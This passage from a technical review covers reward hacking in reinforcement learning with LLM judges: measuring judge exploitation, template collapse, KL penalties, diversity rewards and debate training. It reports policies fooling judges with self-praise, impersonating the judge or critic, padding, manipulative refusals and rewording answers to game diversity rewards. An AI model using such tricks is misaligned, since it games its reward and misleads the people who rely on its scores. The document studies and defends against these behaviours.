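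The researchers argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This makes the change in the gap between the curves more informative than its size. However, a held-out judge that scores long answers lower would also give falling scores if the policy's answers got longer, even if they got no worse. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't rule out errors that change with the policy. They therefore also looked at the outputs, which had become uniform and template-like late in training.

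The held-out judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a medical policy on rubric scores and then checked it against physician-written criteria. Before training, a judge from the training judge's family passed the policy while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of these criteria. After training, the two judges disagreed in this way on nearly half.

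But a single outside judge may not be enough either. The same paper had two judges compare trained and untrained policies without a rubric. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On science questions, the figures were 1% and 90%, respectively.

### A panel of three judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge marked each rubric criterion as met or not met, so the rewards were pointwise rather than rank-based.

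The exploitation rate, calculated every 25 steps, is the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel judges rejected. This measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count toward the rate if even one panel judge accepts it as met.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
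| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress late in training was not confirmed by any panel judge. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept rising until the end of training. For a judge that ranks, an equivalent measure would be the share of sibling pairs whose order all three panel judges reverse.

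Part of the problem remained with the better judge because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Held-out judges should therefore make some comparisons without the training rubric.

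Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the software then measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's score never signaled that training should stop.

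The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but its judgments may still be wrong because its members could share weaknesses with the training judge. Each configuration was also trained only once.

### Questions with known answers

A small set of questions with known answers can expose a judge that accepts wrong ones, even if the real task has no checkable answers. Zhou's hidden anchor worked this way. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) repeated the check on grade-school mathematics with 12 combinations of policy and judge, again with pointwise rewards. In one combination, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level in any of the 12.

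One accepted solution had the correct number of pictures for each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The error is easy to miss because everything before it is right.

Measuring accuracy with both sampling and greedy decoding helps distinguish new ability from a loss of diversity within a prompt. Accuracy on sampled training answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but Wang examined four of them after 50 steps and found that the policy had mostly become less random. In one case, sampled answers to new problems became 13 points more accurate, while greedy answers improved by less than half a point.

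Exploitation shows up as a rise in the judge's acceptance rate without a rise in accuracy. Flat accuracy alone doesn't prove that the judge is the cause. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no detectable gain.

For factual questions, a program can search each answer for the reference answer. In the April 2026 case study *When the Judge Gets Played*, this check found the reference answer in 6.7% of the trained model's answers, while GPT-4o accepted 31.3%. For the untrained model, the figures were 8.0% and 5.3%, so the large gap appeared only with training. Text matching is crude, since an answer can mention the right name and still assert something else, but headings don't affect its results as they do the judge's.

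### Reading the answers

Metrics detect only the problems someone thought to measure, so people should also read samples. A random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in 5% of all answers. Reading answers to the same prompt side by side reveals a loss of diversity within that prompt, while comparing answers to unrelated prompts reveals a shared template. The best place to look for exploitation is in pairs of answers that the training judge and a held-out judge rank differently.

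Some problems are obvious from a single response. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained medical policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters.

Once readers suspect a habit, software can count how often it appears. In the April 2026 case, 59% of the policy's answers on one of the two question sets had headings, and 55% had invented "Key context" sections. In any other run, at most 22% of answers had headings and at most 13% had such sections.

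### Reading the signals together

Every check needs a baseline from before reinforcement learning, because a policy may already be narrow when training starts. The patterns in the table can overlap, as they did in the policy that answered almost any request with the same manipulative refusal. The table combines the measurements above with inferences from how ranks work, so it can guide diagnosis but has not been tested as a procedure.

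| Check | Healthy training | Loss of diversity within a prompt | Template collapse | Exploitation of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | steady or falling slowly | falls sharply | can stay high | no fixed pattern |
| Matching outlines to prompts | near its baseline | near its baseline | falls toward chance | falls only if the exploit is also a template |
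| Agreement between repeated rankings | steady or falling slowly | falls as siblings become alike | falls if only trivial differences remain | can stay high |
| Win rate against the starting policy, training judge | rises | rises or levels off | rises if the judge likes the template | rises |
| Same win rate, held-out judges without the rubric | rises | levels off | rises only if they also like the template | levels off or falls |
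| Questions with known answers | accuracy holds or rises | sampled accuracy approaches greedy accuracy | no fixed pattern | acceptance rises, accuracy doesn't |
| Reading samples | answers fit their requests | one answer, repeated | one outline for unrelated requests | padding, self-praise or invented requirements |

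## Ways to prevent or undo the collapse

GRPO's usual objective already includes one defense against collapse, the KL penalty. Its effect on a template is easy to calculate and is weak at common settings.

### How far a KL penalty holds a template back

The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the reward, the reference model and the weight β together define a target distribution, which training then tries to match. In that target, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), where R is its reward. If a share p of answers uses a template, the target satisfies

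$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta A}{\beta}$$

where ΔA is the gap in advantage between templated and other answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same formula for right and wrong answers, with a reward gap of 1. It carries over to percentile rewards because the template's gap stays the same however common the template becomes.

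The table starts from a reference model that uses the template in 5% of its answers, with strictly ranked groups of eight.

| Template's win probability | Final share, β = 0.04 | Final share, β = 0.1 | β that would hold it at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 71% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 99% | 53% | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.02 |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.84 |

The penalty therefore restrains only weak preferences. Many runs use far smaller weights than these. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses a weight of 0.001 to train a language model on grade-school mathematics. At that weight, even a template that wins 51% of comparisons would take over completely.

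Raising β also limits useful habits, because the formula is the same for them as for a template. If 5% of the policy's plans include a check of the last train's time, and including it wins 60% of comparisons, a β of 0.1 holds that habit at 53% too.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that no answer's probability falls to zero. A policy that uses one template 99% of the time can still meet that condition. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small KL weight β can even cause collapse. The ideal target may be a varied distribution that the model can't represent, in which case training settles on a few good answers. In the experiments described earlier with judges that gave no reasoning, KL weights of up to 0.1 didn't prevent reward hacking.

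### Where the penalty goes

The table assumes that training follows the true gradient of the penalty, but common GRPO software doesn't follow it. The software adds K3, an estimate of the divergence, to the loss. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), K3 has the right value on average but the wrong gradient. For freshly sampled answers, its average gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* also finds that GRPO's penalty does not lead to the exponential rule.

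The plasticity paper also gives a formula for this opposite direction. Under it, a template with a win probability of 0.6 settles at 88% for β = 0.04 and 70% for β = 0.1. With a win probability of 0.95, it reaches 97% and 93%, so the conclusion is much the same. K3 can also destabilize training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that K3's gradient puts very large weight on words to which the policy now assigns much lower probability than the reference model does, and corrects the estimate to avoid this.

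*What Broke & Why* recommends subtracting the KL cost from the reward instead. With percentile rewards, this also makes the penalty about three times as strong, because GRPO divides the cost by the rewards' standard deviation (0.327), along with the raw reward gap of 0.1. The 0.6 template then settles at 39% for β = 0.04 and 13% for β = 0.1. Readers therefore need to know where the KL cost was applied to interpret a reported β.

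*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely writes, until all good answers have the same probability in the target distribution. With this change, language models and a molecule-design model produced more varied outputs without a loss of quality. But the method needs a threshold for what counts as good, and a ranking doesn't supply one.

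### Honest ties

Once the answers all follow a template, strict rankings still produce full-sized updates even though the answers barely differ. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same problem in training a model to predict how software environments respond. When the judge had to pick the real response from two nearly identical ones, its choice was an unreliable signal whichever one it picked.

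The remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. If two answers are identical, swapping them doesn't change the judge's prompt, so a judge without random sampling picks the same position both times and the pair ties. Eight identical answers therefore produce no update.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo much of this benefit. If only one of the 28 pairs in a group has a clear winner, the winner gets 0.571, the loser 0.429 and the other six answers 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.036, so the winner and loser get advantages of +2 and −2, larger than any in a strict ranking. Dividing by a constant 0.327 in every group instead gives them advantages of +0.22 and −0.22.

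Allowing ties also doesn't slow the spread of a template that the judge prefers. Suppose a judge consistently prefers the template in 20% of mixed pairs and picks by position in the rest. If each pair is judged once in random order, the template wins 60% of comparisons. If each pair is judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as ties, the template wins 20% and ties 80%, which also averages 60% when a tie counts as half a win. Ties are still worth having because they stop the random drift after saturation, but judging both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

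### Anchors from outside the group

Stored anchors give the reward an absolute standard, and training on a prompt stops once all siblings beat every anchor.

A preferred template can become dominant before that happens. If templated answers always beat the anchors and plain answers beat them 80% of the time, every difference in reward favors the template. In a group of seven templated answers and one plain answer that loses to an anchor, the plain answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Training stops favoring the template only when no answers lose to the anchors, and by then most of the plain answers may be gone.

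Easier anchors would reduce the pressure toward the template, since plain answers would also beat them, but they would also leave the policy less to learn. No known experiment tests whether anchors slow template collapse.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the initial policy's answers as an outside standard. It sets a quality threshold for each prompt from those answers and gives a diversity bonus only to answers above it. Without such a threshold, a policy could earn the bonus with irrelevant or malformed text.

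### Rewards for varied answers to one prompt

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPR-GDE, which combines a diversity bonus with pairwise judging. The method splits each group of answers into pairs and judges every pair in both orders. It drops pairs whose verdict changes with the order and reduces the reward for winning answers that are long. A group of eight needs only eight judge calls, but each answer is compared with only one other.

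The diversity bonus depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The answer whose embedding is farthest from its subgroup's average gets a bonus of 1, and the closest gets 0. If all the distances are nearly equal, no answer gets a bonus.

Cao and colleagues trained three small models to play characters. The table gives the number of clusters the answers form when grouped by meaning, and a rating of the general quality of the in-character answers.

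| Model | Clusters before training | Clusters, GRPO | Clusters, PPR-GDE | Quality, GRPO | Quality, PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 | 2.44 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 | 2.99 | 2.25 |

PPR-GDE kept more variety than GRPO but still lost much of what the models had at the start. When Cao and colleagues removed the bonus from the 3B run, the number of clusters fell from 2.27 to 1.84 and the quality rating rose from 2.60 to 2.81, so the bonus adds variety but lowers quality somewhat. Without the bonus, the pairwise reward left slightly fewer clusters than GRPO with scores (1.98), which weakly suggests that comparisons narrow answers more than scores do. When they kept the bonus but replaced the comparisons with scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the rating for staying in character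 fell from 4.99 to 4.22, apparently because the policy gained variety by departing from the role.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reward coverage over the group. They trained models to pick one item from a list of L valid options. With their method, GAPO, a valid answer that makes up a share f of the group's valid answers gets

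$$r = 1 - \left(f - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

and an invalid answer gets −1. If a group of eight picks from four cities and chooses Paris four times, Rome twice, and London and Oslo once each, Paris earns 0.75, Rome 1, and the other two 1.125.

The added variety carried over to questions without a list of valid answers. When asked 500 times to name something from a category, such as a city or a celebrity, Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 24 different answers before training and 147 after. Its stories, poems and jokes also became more varied, with the average distance between embeddings rising from 0.20 to 0.41. The relative gain stated in the paper's text is larger than its table supports. The reward can't be applied directly to travel plans, because they have no list of valid answers to count.

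### Penalizing one outline across prompts

Neither method penalizes a shared template. PPR-GDE compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so eight plans with different trains could earn the bonus even if those plans and the answers to every other prompt all used the same table and packing list.

A penalty against template collapse has to compare answers to different prompts. Software could remove names and details from each answer, compare its outline with those of answers to unrelated prompts, and subtract a constant c times the share that match. If other answers have no common outline, the template's advantage in reward becomes

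$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} - c\,p$$

where w is its win probability. The template stops spreading at p = (w − 1/2)/c. With c = 0.5, a template that wins 60% of comparisons settles at 20% of answers, and one that wins 95% settles at 90%. With c = 1, they settle at 10% and 45%. The KL penalty also pushes back harder as a template spreads, but at common weights its push stays small until the template has almost taken over. This penalty grows in proportion to the template's share, so it can stop even a strong preference earlier.

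The penalty has to start early, because once all eight responses in a group use the template, they receive the same penalty and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The penalty would also lower the reward for formats that suit many prompts, such as short direct answers, unless the software exempts them. No known experiment has tested it with ranked rewards. The closest example is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which subtracted each research idea's word overlap with ideas from the previous epoch from its reward.

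### When the policy exploits the diversity reward

A policy can reword a template instead of abandoning it. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics training run that rewarded varied text, and found that 80.6% of the gain in variety came from solutions that looked different but used the same method.

They then used a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to group the correct solutions by approach during training, and rewarded solutions from small groups. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, measured the result. Its judgments matched human labels on 85% of pairs. The table gives the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. In the formulas, n is the number of solutions that share an approach.

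| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Held-out judge | Training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Diversity reward 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Diversity reward 1/√n, smoothed | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Diversity reward 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

All three diversity rewards left less real variety than training without one. The training judge's count also fell, but much less than the held-out judge's. With the 1/√n reward, the drops were 18% and 38%. The policy had learned to write solutions that looked different mainly to the training judge. Any diversity reward therefore needs a separate measure of diversity, and a software check of outlines is probably harder to fool than a second language-model judge.

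### Changing what the judge prefers

The remedies above leave the judge's preference for the template in place. Reducing that preference is more effective, because training does not push the policy toward a template whose win probability is 0.5.

Rubric items specific to the prompt can help prevent or undo the collapse. For the question about luggage lockers, an item might require the answer to say in its first sentence whether the station has any. Adding a summary table or a packing list doesn't help an answer meet that requirement. Such items stop helping once every answer in the group satisfies them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups at one checkpoint. A judge that had to rank those answers would rely on its general preferences instead.

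Designers can also write the rubric so that known tricks earn no credit. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that added criteria against long self-evaluations after policies used such passages to fool the grader. *OPD Before RL* regraded answers that claimed to be correct, telling the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.

A correctness gate is safer for anything a program can check. For example, software can move every plan that reaches Tianjin after 22:00 to the bottom before computing percentiles. *Qwen-AgentWorld* bases part of its reward on such rules because a policy can learn to raise the judge's scores by inserting self-praise. It also shows the judge only the extracted prediction. A gate doesn't change the order of the plans that pass, so a template can still spread among them.

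A reward that keeps changing is harder for the policy to fit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues grade each group on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, using the same subset for every response in the group. This needs no extra judge calls. It should discourage templates built to satisfy particular criteria, but probably not a general preference for tables.

Averaging the rankings of several judges helps if their preferences differ. If a template wins 60% of comparisons with one judge, 50% with a second and 45% with a third, its average is 51.7%. A KL penalty can hold back this weaker preference. With a fixed divisor of 0.327 and a β of 0.1, the template settles at 8% of outputs, instead of 53% with the first judge alone. Using three judges takes three times as much judging compute. Neither averaging judges nor replacing the judge during training helps with a preference that all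 the judges share.

### Debate training

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds an opponent instead. One policy plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who writes a short critique of her solution. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. After training, only Alice's first answer is used.

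Without Bob, the policy developed something close to a template for persuasion, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of outputs when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, these tricks did not appear late in training, and the judge stayed about as accurate as before.

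Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because nobody can tell exactly when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

Debate is slower and harder to run. The learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's long critiques won almost every debate, so the final runs limited them to 50 to 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold text and emphatic language. Versions that allowed draws, or used a critic that didn't learn, did no better than training without debate.

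These results are all for math problems with a single solution. The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists tasks without checkable answers as future work. With ranked rewards, a critic could write a short objection to each of the eight plans before the judge ranks them, for example that the user didn't ask for a packing list. It is unknown whether this would reduce a judge's preference for a template.

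### Recovering a run that has collapsed

There appears to be no published account of a policy that collapsed under a judge's rewards and then recovered. The safest response is to stop training, return to a checkpoint saved before the template began to spread, correct the judge, and test again.

Continuing to train the collapsed policy with a better judge is slow, because the policy rarely writes the answers that training should now reward. If the corrected judge ranks the template lower in 60% of comparisons, then in the earlier growth model with ordinary gradient ascent, reducing the template from 95% of answers to 50% takes about 80 steps. Starting from 99% takes about 350 steps, and starting from 99.9% takes about 3,300. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found a similar problem with rewards for checkable answers. When they prompted collapsed models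 to use other strategies, those strategies had become increasingly hard to reach.

The right checkpoint to return to is one where the template is still about as common as it was before training. The checkpoint with the highest judge score is probably too late. The team can find when the template began to spread by counting shared openings or outlines in the stored rollouts, if it saved both rollouts and checkpoints often enough.

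Some training recipes update the KL reference model during the run, in which case the reference model also has to be restored to an earlier version. If the reference model used the template in 95% of its answers and β were 0.1, the policy would still use the template in 47% of answers, even though the corrected judge prefers the alternatives 60% of the time.

Before restarting training, the team should measure the judge's preference for the template. Software or another model can add the template to some answers and remove it from others without changing their content, and the judge can compare the two versions of each answer in both orders. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 400 pairs, which is too wide to rule out a harmful preference, and about 2 points with 2,400 pairs.

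Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough, since the manipulative policy described earlier kept fooling its gold-standard judge after several rewrites. When the template consists of formatting, removing headings and tables before the judge reads the answers is more dependable. The correction should cover all prompts, not only those where someone noticed the template, because the DeepMind experiments suggest that tricks for convincing a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

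The new run should first go past the step where the old one began to collapse, with the matching test and a held-out judge running throughout. Even if the old template stays rare, the team should look for a new one, because the next most rewarding habit can now spread more easily.
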